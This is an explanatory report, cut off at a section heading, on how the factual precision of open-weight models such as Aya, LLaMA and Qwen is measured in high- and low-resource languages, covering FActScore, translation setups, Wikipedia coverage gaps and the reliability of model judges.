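# Factual precision of open-weight language models across high- and low-resource languages

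## What is factual precision, and what makes a language high- or low-resource?

Large language models generate text one word or word piece at a time, after training on very large collections of writing. People use them to write and to look things up, often in languages other than English. The text is usually fluent, but some of its statements are false. Factual precision is the share of a text's statements that are correct. That share may drop when a model writes in Hindi or Swahili instead of English, depending on how the model learned from text that is unevenly distributed across languages. The result also depends on how researchers measure precision, because they first built their fact-checking tools for English.

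Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Multilingual tests on long texts such as biographies have mainly covered three families of these models, Aya, LLaMA and Qwen.

### Hallucination

Researchers call false or unsupported output "hallucination", though the word has shifted in meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

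Whether a statement counts as an error can depend on whether the older or the newer meaning is used. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was right, but the article did not mention it, so adding it was a faithfulness error, meaning a statement that departs from a text supplied to the model, whether or not it is true of the world. The same summary named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", which was unfaithful and also factually wrong, since no Conservative MP has that name.

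The two kinds of error overlapped heavily in the systems of that time. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries alongside its article. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinated material, and when a summary added information from outside the article, that information was wrong more than 90% of the time. Models pretrained on general text did better and added more true information.

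Later surveys keep the distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations, and *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* adds a further case, a model contradicting its own earlier output. The multilingual work on biographies concerns only factual errors. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) tests all three model families in 19 languages and counts only conflicts with established outside knowledge. Hallucination in this sense is fluent output that is factually wrong or unsupported by the reference used to check it.

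The second half of that definition matters because a verdict always depends on the reference. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. They propose that every test should state what it takes as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A claim can then be true, false or unknown. Many automatic scores don't separate unknown claims from false ones, which does little harm if the reference is a large encyclopaedia but more if it is a small one.

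### Atomic facts and FActScore

The most widely used measure of factual precision in long texts is FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) in *FACTSCORE*. It checks atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because they often mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of sentences did in biographies by ChatGPT, a closed model.

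For example, one sentence in a generated biography of Ylona Garcia listed television shows in which she had supposedly appeared, and it split into eight atomic facts. Annotators found support in Wikipedia for four, including that she appeared in a show named ASAP. They found none for her appearing in two other shows. They marked as irrelevant the last two facts, which only described those other shows as television programmes. Irrelevant facts count toward the total (the published percentages only add up that way), so this sentence would score 4 out of 8.

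The automatic version of the method runs in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, sentence by sentence, after seeing some worked examples.
2. For each fact, a search program retrieves passages from the knowledge source, which is the reference collection for the check. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of April 2023 and took five passages from the page about the person.
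3. A second model, the evaluator model, receives the passages and the fact with the question "True or False?". The model that wrote the biography is the subject model.
4. The program computes the share of supported facts in each text, then averages over texts.

For a text y with a set A of atomic facts, and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A

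The bracket equals 1 if the knowledge source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. If a biography contains 20 atomic facts and the knowledge source supports 14 of them, its factual precision is 14/20, or 0.70.

The last step gives every text the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose a second biography has 60 facts, of which 54 are supported. It scores 0.90, and the two texts average 0.80. Pooling all 80 facts would give 0.85. Studies that pool facts or words are therefore not strictly comparable with studies that average over texts.

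Every fact in a text also has equal weight, so a wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong year for a minor film role. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) computes precision cumulatively through an answer and shows that when the key information is wrong, the score starts low and climbs as the answer gets longer. The final score of a long answer can therefore obscure its most serious mistake.

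The score also measures whether Wikipedia supports a fact, so a true fact can be marked as unsupported. Min and colleagues told annotators to use that label both when Wikipedia contradicted a fact and when it had nothing on it. They then searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found support for three. That is a modest error for English Wikipedia, but the sample is small and the result may not hold for encyclopaedias with far less coverage.

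In the human evaluation, which was entirely in English, two closed models without search, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, scored 42.5% and 58.3%, and the search-based system PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in the available text. If a model makes more errors about people on whom little text exists, it may also make more errors in languages in which little text exists. The comparison is imperfect because a fact that is rare in Swahili text may be common in English text, and a model could in principle use it when writing in Swahili.

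### The penalty for short texts

Many multilingual results include a penalty for short texts that is not part of the original method by Min and colleagues. Their paper states that the score does not penalise a model for writing fewer facts. The penalty comes from the software, and a release note reposted by Safety CLI says it is meant to penalise very short texts. The note compares it to the penalty in BLEU, an older score for machine translation.

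In the code released by Min (2023), a text with more than 10 atomic facts keeps its score. For a text with n facts, where n is 10 or fewer, the program multiplies the score by

exp(1 − 10/n)

The factor equals 1 at ten facts and then drops fast.

| Atomic facts in the text | Penalty factor | Score if 80% of facts are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

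The score of a text with 5 facts, 4 of them supported, therefore falls from 0.80 to about 0.29. A text with only one fact scores almost zero, even if that fact is correct.

According to the documentation, ten facts take up roughly two sentences, and the penalty will not usually change the ranking of systems unless some of them consistently write overly short texts. This is reasonable for comparing English chatbots but less so for comparing languages, because one model may write a full page in English and two sentences in a language it handles badly. If a model is right 80% of the time in two languages, but its biographies contain 20 facts in one and 5 in the other, the penalised scores are 0.80 and 0.29, even though the texts are equally accurate.

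The effect on real results depends on how many texts fall below the threshold. Chataigner and colleagues apply the penalty at its default setting. When they prompted models in the target language and translated the answers, biographies averaged 82 facts in English and 34 in the low-resource group. Both averages are well above ten, and they discard answers with fewer than 20 distinct words, so most texts are probably not penalised. But an average of 34 can include many very short texts, and only scores calculated without the penalty would show its effect. These are easy to obtain because the software reports the unpenalised score alongside the penalised one, and setting the threshold to zero removes the penalty.

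The printed formula also differs from the released code. Chataigner and colleagues print the factor as exp((1 − 10)/n), which gives 0.17 for a text of five facts, while the code gives 0.37. Under the printed version, a text with ten facts would lose 59% of its score and a text with eleven would lose nothing. A jump that large looks more like a mistake in the write-up than a deliberate change, but anyone reproducing the numbers would need to check which version the program ran.

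### What precision leaves out

Without the penalty, scores are distorted in the opposite direction. A model can score higher by writing less, because precision does not measure what a text omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but stops before explaining how she became queen. Its precision is high even though it omits the main event of her life.

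Refusals have a similar effect. Abstention means that a model declines to answer or leaves out a claim because it is unsure. When it declines to answer, the prompt doesn't count toward the average, so a model that answers only about famous people will look more accurate than one that tries to answer about everyone. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

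Their own figures show why those extra numbers are needed. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both early open-weight models derived from LLaMA, score almost the same with ChatGPT as the evaluator model, at 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca writes about 17 facts per biography, while Vicuna writes about 46. That works out to roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts per biography from Alpaca, and 18 supported and 28 unsupported from Vicuna. Precision alone isn't enough to judge which biography is better, because that depends on whether the reader minds omissions or errors more.

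Length also affects precision directly. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured the precision of a model's biographies at different lengths and found about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. Min and colleagues had earlier found that facts near the end of a biography were less often correct than facts near the start. They suggest that widely repeated details such as nationality tend to come first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A model that writes more briefly in one language therefore has an advantage of a few percentage points in that language.

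Some newer scores also measure recall, meaning how much of the desired amount of correct information a text contains. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses F1@K, where K is a target number of facts, set at the median for the answers being compared. If S is the number of supported facts in a text, precision P is S divided by the number of facts in the text, and recall R is S/K, capped at 1. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). With K at 20, the text with 14 of 20 facts supported has P = 0.70 and R = 0.70, and scores 0.70. The text with 4 of 5 supported has P = 0.80 and R = 0.20, and scores 0.32, close to the 0.29 it gets under the length penalty. F1@K is more transparent than the length penalty because precision and recall can be seen separately. However, it counts facts regardless of which ones they are, so it would not catch the missing accession of Mary I.

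The same problem comes up in training, where a reward for precision alone would favour a model that wrote one safe sentence and stopped. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a reward term that grows with the logarithm of the number of correct facts, so each additional correct fact raises the reward by less than the one before.

### Resource level

The resource level of a language is the amount of text that exists in it for training a model. Nobody can count this exactly. The usual stand-in is the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the size of its Wikipedia serves as a second indicator. Chataigner and colleagues list both for their 19 languages. The following eight show the range:

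| Language | Group in the study | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers (millions) | Wikipedia pages (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Very high | 46.45% | 1,456 | 6,832 |
| Chinese | High | 4.17% | 1,138 | 1,423 |
| Polish | High | 1.76% | 41 | 1,620 |
| Hungarian | Medium | 0.56% | 17 | 543 |
| Hindi | Medium | 0.18% | 610 | 162 |
| Bengali | Low | 0.10% | 273 | 154 |
| Malay | Low | 0.07% | 290 | 377 |
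| Swahili | Low | 0.008% | 72 | 80 |

A language's resource level reflects how much text is available in it, not how many people speak it. Hindi has 610 million speakers, about fifteen times as many as Polish, but Polish has nearly ten times Hindi's share of Common Crawl and ten times as many Wikipedia pages. English has just over twice as many speakers as Hindi but about 260 times its share of Common Crawl.

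The groups are convenient, but the lines between them are somewhat arbitrary. Hindi counts as medium at 0.18% and Bengali as low at 0.10%, although their web shares are much closer than those of Bengali and Swahili, which has less than a tenth of Bengali's share. The two indicators can also rank languages differently. Malay has a smaller web share than Hindi but more than twice as many Wikipedia pages. This matters for tests that use each language's own Wikipedia as the knowledge source, because the size of the encyclopaedia affects the checking and possibly also the model's training.

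A share of Common Crawl is also an indirect measure of training data. According to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, the percentages count pages by their main language, not words, so a language with short pages would look better supplied than it is. Developers also filter the archive and add other sources. The broad imbalance is still clear. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier, and Spanish second at 6.0%.

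### The Aya, LLaMA and Qwen families

Cohere, a Canadian company, makes the Aya models and designs them for multilingual use. LLaMA comes from Meta in the United States and Qwen from Alibaba in China. Each family contains several generations, and each generation comes in several sizes, which developers give as the number of parameters in billions (B). Chataigner and colleagues tested the following versions and compiled the languages that each developer officially supports:

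| Version | Sizes | Officially supported among the 19 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 8B, 35B | 12: English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Polish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Persian, Korean, Arabic, Hindi |
| LLaMA-3 | 8B, 70B | 5: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Thai |
| Qwen2 | 7B, 72B | 15: all except Hungarian, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese |

LLaMA-3 also supports German, Italian and Portuguese, which were not in the test. Official support means the developer says the model should work well in a language. Models can often write in other languages too, because their training data included some text in those languages.

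These versions date from 2024, and all three companies have since released newer models. Qwen2's score in Tamil may not apply to a later Qwen model, which could do considerably better if it was trained on more Tamil.

Official support and resource level also tend to go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Aya-23 and LLaMA-3 support none of the five languages in the study's low-resource group, and Qwen2 supports only Bengali and Malay. Comparing high- and low-resource languages is therefore to a large extent comparing supported and unsupported ones. Hindi and Hungarian are the useful exceptions, because all three developers support Hindi and none supports Hungarian, which has three times Hindi's share of Common Crawl. Models should be more accurate in Hungarian if the amount of web text matters more, and in Hindi if deliberate support does.

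## How is factual precision measured outside English, and how far can the score be trusted?

To use FActScore in a language other than English, researchers have to choose a language for the prompt, decide whether to translate the answer, and pick the Wikipedia edition to check it against. These choices can change the score of the same text by more than ten points.

### Three setups

Chataigner and colleagues compared three setups, using 485 people who have a Wikipedia page in all 19 of their languages.

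| Setup | Prompt | Text that the evaluator model checks | Knowledge source | Added sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-reference | In the language | The original answer | That language's Wikipedia | Gaps in that Wikipedia, and an evaluator model that reads the language badly |
| Translated | In the language | An English translation | English Wikipedia | Translation mistakes, and local facts that English Wikipedia lacks |
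| English-prompt | In English, asking for an answer in the language | An English translation | English Wikipedia | The same as for the translated setup, plus more answers in the wrong language |

The native-reference and translated setups score the same answers, so any difference between their scores comes from how the answers are checked. In the high-resource group, which excludes English, the answers averaged 69.3% when translated and checked against English Wikipedia, and 58.5% when checked against the native-language editions. In the medium-resource group, the averages were 61.3% and 47.8%.

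The difference was only about three points (47.6% and 44.4%) in the low-resource group, where small Wikipedias should have had the largest effect. One possible reason is that the evaluator model split the texts into facts inconsistently. It extracted an average of 34 facts from the low-resource answers in translation and 53 from the same answers in the original languages, whereas in the high- and medium-resource groups it extracted more from the translations.

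The three setups are nearly the same test in English, where there is nothing to translate and only one Wikipedia to use, so the differences between their English results give a rough idea of the noise. The average scores ranged from 70.3% to 73.7%, and the number of facts from 79 to 103. A three-point difference between setups may therefore mean very little.

The evaluator model was Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Chataigner and colleagues found that its scores differed by 9 to 11 points from Min and colleagues' human labels for English, and they had no human labels for the other 18 languages. In the native-reference setup, Mistral also translated the facts into English in most languages without being told to, so this setup partly relied on translation by a weak translator.

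Even a completely accurate text would not score 100%. English Wikipedia usually scored between 90% and 100% when Chataigner and colleagues checked it against itself. They describe their knowledge source as Wikipedia "summaries". If these were only the opening sections of the articles, a true detail from further down the page would have counted as an error.

The English-prompt setup gave the highest averages in every group, but few Swahili speakers would ask for a Swahili text in English. Chataigner and colleagues prefer the translated setup because it keeps the prompt in the user's language.

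### Multi-FAct and the effect of translation

The translated setup is only as good as the translation. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, tested this in nine languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. GPT-4 translates the prompt "Write a biography of {name}", and native speakers check the translation.
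2. The subject model writes a biography in the language.
3. GPT-3.5 translates the biography into English.
4. Mistral 7B splits the translation into atomic facts.
5. Two programs check each fact against the English Wikipedia article. Mistral 7B reads retrieved passages and answers true or false. A smaller model, NPM, hides the words of the fact in turn and estimates how likely each one is, given the article. A fact counts as supported only if it passes both checks.

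To test whether translation distorts the score, Shafayat and colleagues used biographies that annotators had already checked for Min and colleagues. That collection covers 183 people, and the annotators corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts before checking them (*OpenFActScore*, 2025). Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a subset of ChatGPT's biographies into the eight other languages, then ran the translations through the pipeline. Translation should not change whether a statement is true, so the pipeline should return the original human score.

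The pipeline's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.84 for the English originals and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the translations, with Bengali the highest. The average error was never more than four points, and it was largest in Chinese, where the pipeline scored too low. Errors for single biographies were much larger, with a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points, so the method is suitable for averages over many texts but not for judging one.

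The choice of tools affected the accuracy of the scores more than the language did. Without NPM, the pipeline overestimated precision by 17 points on average, and adding NPM reduced the average error to almost zero. With Google Translate in place of GPT-3.5, the scores were nearly four points too low on average and nearly nine points too low in Chinese. Shafayat and colleagues avoided Google Translate because it did not keep a person's gender consistent within a text.

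This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 can translate such texts back into English without losing many facts. It is weaker evidence about texts that a model composes in Bengali or Swahili, because the test texts began as fluent English and a strong model translated them. A model that writes poor Bengali may produce sentences that no translator can interpret reliably. Tests built this way are common. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their language versions were translations from English.

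### Errors at each step in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), two closed models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, each wrote 100 biographies directly in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, which represent high, medium and low resource levels. Two native speakers per language then checked the facts. Their agreement, measured as kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.73 and 0.80. These labels let Kim and colleagues test most of the pipeline one step at a time.

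Fact extraction already went wrong more often in Bengali. The table gives the average number of errors per sentence, from a sample of about 180 sentences per language.

| Model that extracts the facts | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B after extra training | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The most common error in GPT-3.5's Bengali output was a "fact" that still contained several pieces of information. GPT-3.5 also produced 19 Bengali facts that had no basis in the source sentence, compared with none in Spanish. These errors matter more because such a fact, if false, lowers the score of a subject model that never wrote it.

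In a small pilot test, open-weight models did badly at extracting facts from sentences without extra training. Aya-101, an early member of the Aya family, returned the original sentence. Training on 42,000 examples of sentences with their facts largely solved the problem for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google.

Retrieval was the next weak point. Kim and colleagues translated the English facts and Wikipedia pages into other languages and ran a multilingual search program on them. For 85.8% of facts in English, 78.3% in Hindi and only 51.8% in Bengali, the program's five results included the passage that the original English program had ranked first. In Bengali, the evaluator model therefore often had to judge a fact without the most relevant passage. The English program's ranking is an imperfect standard, but it was used for every language.

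The evaluator models were also biased. Compared with native speakers who used the same Wikipedia, Gemini Pro scored the texts too low in all three languages and GPT-4 scored them too high. GPT-3.5 scored them too high in Spanish and Arabic but about right in Bengali. Mistral 7B scored them about right in Spanish and Arabic but much too low in Bengali. An evaluator model that works well in one language can thus create a false gap between languages, as Mistral would in a comparison of Spanish with Bengali.

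GPT-4 accepted more facts than the native speakers did, mostly because it relied on memorized knowledge. Kim and colleagues examined 180 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the native speakers. In 100 of them, GPT-4 had accepted a fact that was missing from the Wikipedia page but correct according to other sources. Accepting such facts can bring the score closer to the truth, but the score then no longer measures agreement with a known reference. Gemini Pro relied less on memory and more on the text the search program retrieved. About a third of its disagreements came from passages that the search had missed or tables that the software had not converted into text.

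Translating the texts and sources into English helped some evaluator models, partly because search works better in English. When Kim and colleagues translated Gemini Pro's Bengali texts and the Bengali Wikipedia pages before the search, the accuracy of the automatic labels rose from 71.9% to 79.5%. When they searched in Bengali and translated afterwards, accuracy was 70.3%, slightly below the original 71.9%. On GPT-4's Bengali texts, translating before the search made almost no difference.

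### How a small Wikipedia turns true statements into errors

The most important result concerns the knowledge source. For 32 biographies in each language, native speakers checked every fact again, this time with the whole internet available. These are the scores for Gemini Pro's texts:

| Who checked, and against what | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, with the native Wikipedia page | 63.3 | 56.4 | 43.8 |
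| Native speakers, with the native Wikipedia page | 75.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Native speakers, with the whole internet | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

Gemini Pro was almost 20 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish by the automatic score, but the gap was less than one point by the best human check.

The middle row shows where the false gap came from. In Bengali, the score fell 24.2 points when native speakers had only the Wikipedia page, and retrieval and evaluation errors in the automatic check lowered it another 14.0. In Spanish, the drops were 7.6 and 12.0 points. The automatic steps therefore lowered the score by about the same amount in both languages, and the poorer coverage of Bengali Wikipedia accounted for 16.6 of the 18.6 points by which the automatic score exaggerated the gap.

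The languages also changed order. Arabic was well ahead of Bengali on the automatic score but almost 13 points behind it in the check against the internet.

FActScore counts a fact as unsupported if the Wikipedia page used to check it does not mention it. For example, a Spanish biography stated that critics had objected to V. S. Naipaul's often pessimistic outlook. Native speakers marked this as unsupported because the Spanish page had nothing on it, although English Wikipedia describes such criticism at length. True statements therefore lower the score more often in languages with shorter Wikipedia articles, even if the model being evaluated is equally accurate in every language.

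Shafayat and colleagues found the same effect with a different method. They translated articles from other Wikipedias into English and used them to score biographies that already had human labels. The error was small for articles in French, Spanish and German and larger for those in Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, and it shrank steadily as the articles got longer.

Article lengths differ greatly between languages, even for well-covered people. Shafayat and colleagues picked 100 people with especially long articles in each language. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words in translation, while the English articles on the same people averaged about 5,000. The Spanish articles averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 6,900 for their English counterparts. Even if a study ensures that every person has a page in every language, as Chataigner and colleagues did, the references can still be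 very unequal. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), which uses a detector that marks individual words instead of atomic facts, reduces the problem by selecting longer articles with more collaborative editing.

In the test by Kim and colleagues, Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia gave more accurate labels than English Wikipedia for well-known local figures. Bengali Wikipedia did worse than English Wikipedia for every type of person, including local ones. But English Wikipedia was also less reliable for people from the Bengali-speaking region than for international figures, so the translated setup has a coverage problem too.

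Kim and colleagues conclude that the score can rank models within one language but is not suitable for comparing a model's performance across languages. They also tested this by having two open-weight evaluator models, Mistral 7B and BLOOMZ, score the same facts in nine languages. Both ranked the subject models in much the same order as GPT-3.5 had in English. But their scores varied considerably between languages, and since the facts were identical, this variation can only have come from the measurement.

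Kim and colleagues tested only closed models, so the size of the effect may differ for Aya, LLaMA or Qwen. They also ran each experiment only once, and with 32 biographies per language, a difference of a few points could be chance.

They also left out texts that the annotators judged irrelevant. These made up 40 of Gemini Pro's 100 Bengali texts, compared with 27 in Spanish, where the model also declined to answer 11 times. If each irrelevant text scored zero and the others kept their scores from the internet check, Gemini Pro would score about 58% in Spanish and 49% in Bengali. This is a harsh way to count, but it shows that the near-equal scores apply only to the usable texts.

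The published figures are also inconsistent. One table gives 74.1% as the accuracy of native speakers who checked Gemini Pro's texts against a single Bengali Wikipedia page, and another gives 89.3%. Only the lower figure fits the scores. If 82.0% of the facts were true but the page supported only 57.8%, at least 24% of the labels must have been wrong.

### Attempts to repair the measurement

Kim and colleagues tried three ways of giving the evaluator model more evidence. They raised the number of Wikipedia passages from 8 to 20, added background text that GPT-4 generated from memory, or let Gemini Pro search with Google instead. The table shows how far each automatic score, again for Gemini Pro's texts, was from the score native speakers gave when they could use the whole internet.

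| Evidence for the evaluator model | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Wikipedia passages | −19.6 | −12.8 | −38.2 |
| 20 Wikipedia passages | −15.9 | −8.6 | −29.4 |
| Wikipedia passages and text from GPT-4 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −22.6 |
| Google search | −1.4 | +3.1 | −6.4 |

Google search worked best overall and reduced the apparent gap between Spanish and Bengali from almost 20 points to about 6. Adding GPT-4's text raised the Bengali and Spanish scores by about the same amount, but the Bengali score was still almost 23 points too low.

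An average score can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. With Google search, the Spanish score was only 1.4 points too low. The evaluator model had labelled 9.1% of all facts false when they were true and 7.7% true when they were false, so the errors nearly cancelled out. It accepted 45% of the false Spanish statements with Google search, compared with 18% when it used eight Wikipedia passages. A score from web search is therefore more useful for comparing averages than for finding the errors in a text.

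Using GPT-4's text as the reference carries a further risk when GPT-4 is also the subject model, because the reference may contain the same mistakes as the text being checked. GPT-4's Spanish biographies contained few false statements, but the evaluator model accepted more than three quarters of them when it used GPT-4's own text as evidence.

Another option is to combine several Wikipedias. When Shafayat and colleagues merged the articles about a person from all the non-English editions in their study, the error dropped to nearly zero. Merging only the Asian-language editions left an error of about 20 points. The method helps little when a person has only one short article in one language.

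Checking a text against more evidence doesn't always make its score more accurate. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) scored texts about rivers, natural disasters and car models in English and Chinese, first using the main Wikipedia page on the subject and then with Wikipedia search results added. In Chinese, the average score fell for every model and every topic when the search results were added. For GPT-5's texts about rivers, it fell from 38% to 20%. Extra evidence cannot make a supported fact unsupported, so much of this drop is probably measurement error.

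The likely explanation is how each study supplied text to its evaluator model. Braslavski and colleagues always gave theirs the five highest-ranked paragraphs, so when they added more pages, less relevant paragraphs could push out useful ones. They suspect that the ranking works less well in Chinese. Kim and colleagues gave their evaluator more passages from the same page, which added text without pushing any out.

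Braslavski and colleagues also checked the score itself in Chinese. They translated the human-labelled English facts and the supporting Wikipedia pages, then used Qwen2.5 7B as the evaluator model. Its average score was 53.9%, compared with the human score of 61.7%. Since the pages came from English Wikipedia, the difference must come from the translation, the search or the evaluator model rather than from poor coverage in Chinese. Many reported gaps between languages are about this size.

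### Language models as judges in low-resource languages

Even with better references, the evaluator model would still need to give the same verdict in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges, including Aya-Expanse 32B, LLaMA-3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The tasks included question answering, translation and summarisation, with the same items in up to 20 languages per task and 25 languages overall. Most answers were short, and none were biographies. Every answer was correct, so a reliable judge should have accepted all of them. Each judge's verdicts were compared across languages, and agreement was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3. It was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly helped.

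Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is when nearly all the answers are correct. In the question-answering test, Aya-Expanse accepted 96.9% of the answers, yet its kappa was only 0.30, because the few answers it rejected varied from language to language. The result for LLaMA-3.3 is more worrying because it rejected about one correct answer in five, and its kappa of 0.07 means that its rejections in one language were almost unrelated to those in another.

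A test with only correct answers cannot show whether an evaluator model accepts false ones. *SWORD* (2026) includes both true and false statements, with 500 true statements and four distorted versions of each in eight languages. Models had to label each statement as true or false from memory. They rejected the distorted versions inconsistently across languages, so an evaluator model that falls back on memory may miss more errors in some languages than in others.

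Weak evidence seems to make the problem worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small models, one from the LLaMA family and one from the Qwen family, on 190 claims in each of four languages. When the researchers deliberately damaged the evidence, accuracy fell more in the lower-resource languages. Translating Greek and Romanian into English recovered part of the loss. In FActScore, a low-resource language is likely to have both problems, because the search also finds worse passages.

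Newer evaluator models may be less affected. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), GPT-5.6, a closed model, labelled claims from biographies, and its labels matched human ones for 75.7% of claims in English, 85.9% in German and 83.1% in Hindi. Agreement was no lower in Hindi than in English, but the German and Hindi samples had only 71 claims each, so the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of several points. The annotators also did not speak German or Hindi and worked from English translations.

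Judging answers in translation can affect the labels. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, a lead annotator labelled machine translations of the answers. Native speakers then reviewed the labels against the original answers and sometimes changed them. The task was different from checking biographies, but translation could affect the labels in the same way wherever people or models judge a text only in translation.

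Many researchers don't check their language-model judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight did not compare the judge with human or other reference labels, and three of those eight covered low-resource languages. Others made the comparison only in English. The review recommends having people check at least a small sample in each target language and reporting how well the judge agrees with them.

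No such check exists for the biographies that Chataigner and colleagues collected from Aya, LLaMA and Qwen. They assumed that Mistral performs equally well in every language, which they acknowledge is not accurate, and they call for a human-labelled benchmark.

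## Do Aya, LLaMA and Qwen make more factual errors in low-resource languages?

On average, these models make more factual errors in low-resource languages. In the biographies that Chataigner and colleagues collected, the six models had a factual precision of 71.8% in English and 47.6% in the low-resource group when Mistral checked translated answers against English Wikipedia. Precision fell by more than 40 points for both Aya models, but LLaMA-3 70B was as precise in the low-resource languages as in English. All six models date from 2024, so these scores describe an earlier generation of models.

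### Scores by resource level

Each model wrote about the same 485 people in 19 languages. American citizens and English speakers dominate the list, probably because everyone on it needed a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages. The prompt had three nearly identical wordings, such as "Tell me a biography of" and "Please give me a biography of". Chataigner and colleagues used each wording both in the target language and in English, with the English version naming the target language. Each model therefore gave 27,645 answers to target-language prompts and as many to English ones, for a total of about 332,000 across all models. They discarded unusable answers, then averaged the scores from the three wordings for each person.

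The table gives the average score of the six models, with the average number of atomic facts per biography in brackets.

| Group | English-prompt | Translated | Native-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% (79) | 71.8% (82) | 70.3% (103) |
| High | 70.2% (68) | 69.3% (73) | 58.5% (65) |
| Medium | 64.7% (54) | 61.3% (59) | 47.8% (49) |
| Low | 56.9% (38) | 47.6% (34) | 44.4% (53) |

Precision falls from each group to the next in all three setups, but the size of the drop depends on the reference. The next table shows how many points each group scored below English.

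| Group | Native-reference | Translated | English-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 22.5 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Low | 25.9 | 24.2 | 16.8 |

When English Wikipedia is the reference for every language, the gap nearly disappears for high-resource languages such as French and Chinese, and shrinks by more than half for medium-resource languages. For low-resource languages, it is still 24.2 points in the translated setup and 16.8 in the English-prompt setup. Limited Wikipedia coverage may therefore explain most of the apparent gap in French or Chinese, but not in Bengali or Swahili.

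Model mistakes may not account for all of the remaining gap, because translation errors and the penalty for short texts can also lower the low-resource scores. However, if the reference contains only the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, the real gap would be larger than the measured one. A long English biography will include many true details that the reference lacks, while a short biography will stay closer to the basics, so the English scores would be too low.

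### More errors per fact, but not per biography

Low-resource biographies are also much shorter, so a higher error rate does not mean more errors in each text. Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of supported and unsupported facts. These are the results for the English-prompt setup:

| Group | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
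| English | 79 | 58 | 21 |
| High | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Medium | 54 | 35 | 19 |
| Low | 38 | 22 | 16 |

These counts are approximate because multiplying two averages does not give the average of the products. If longer biographies tend to be more accurate, for example, the true number of supported facts is somewhat higher.

The number of unsupported facts changes little, from 21 in English to 16 in the low-resource group, but the number of supported facts falls by more than half. Low-resource biographies therefore contain much less information, and more than two in five of their statements are unsupported, compared with about one in four in English.

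The translated setup, in which people prompted the models in the low-resource languages themselves, gives a slightly worse result for that group. Biographies contained about 16 supported and 18 unsupported facts each, so more than half of the facts were unsupported.

### Variation between biographies and between prompts

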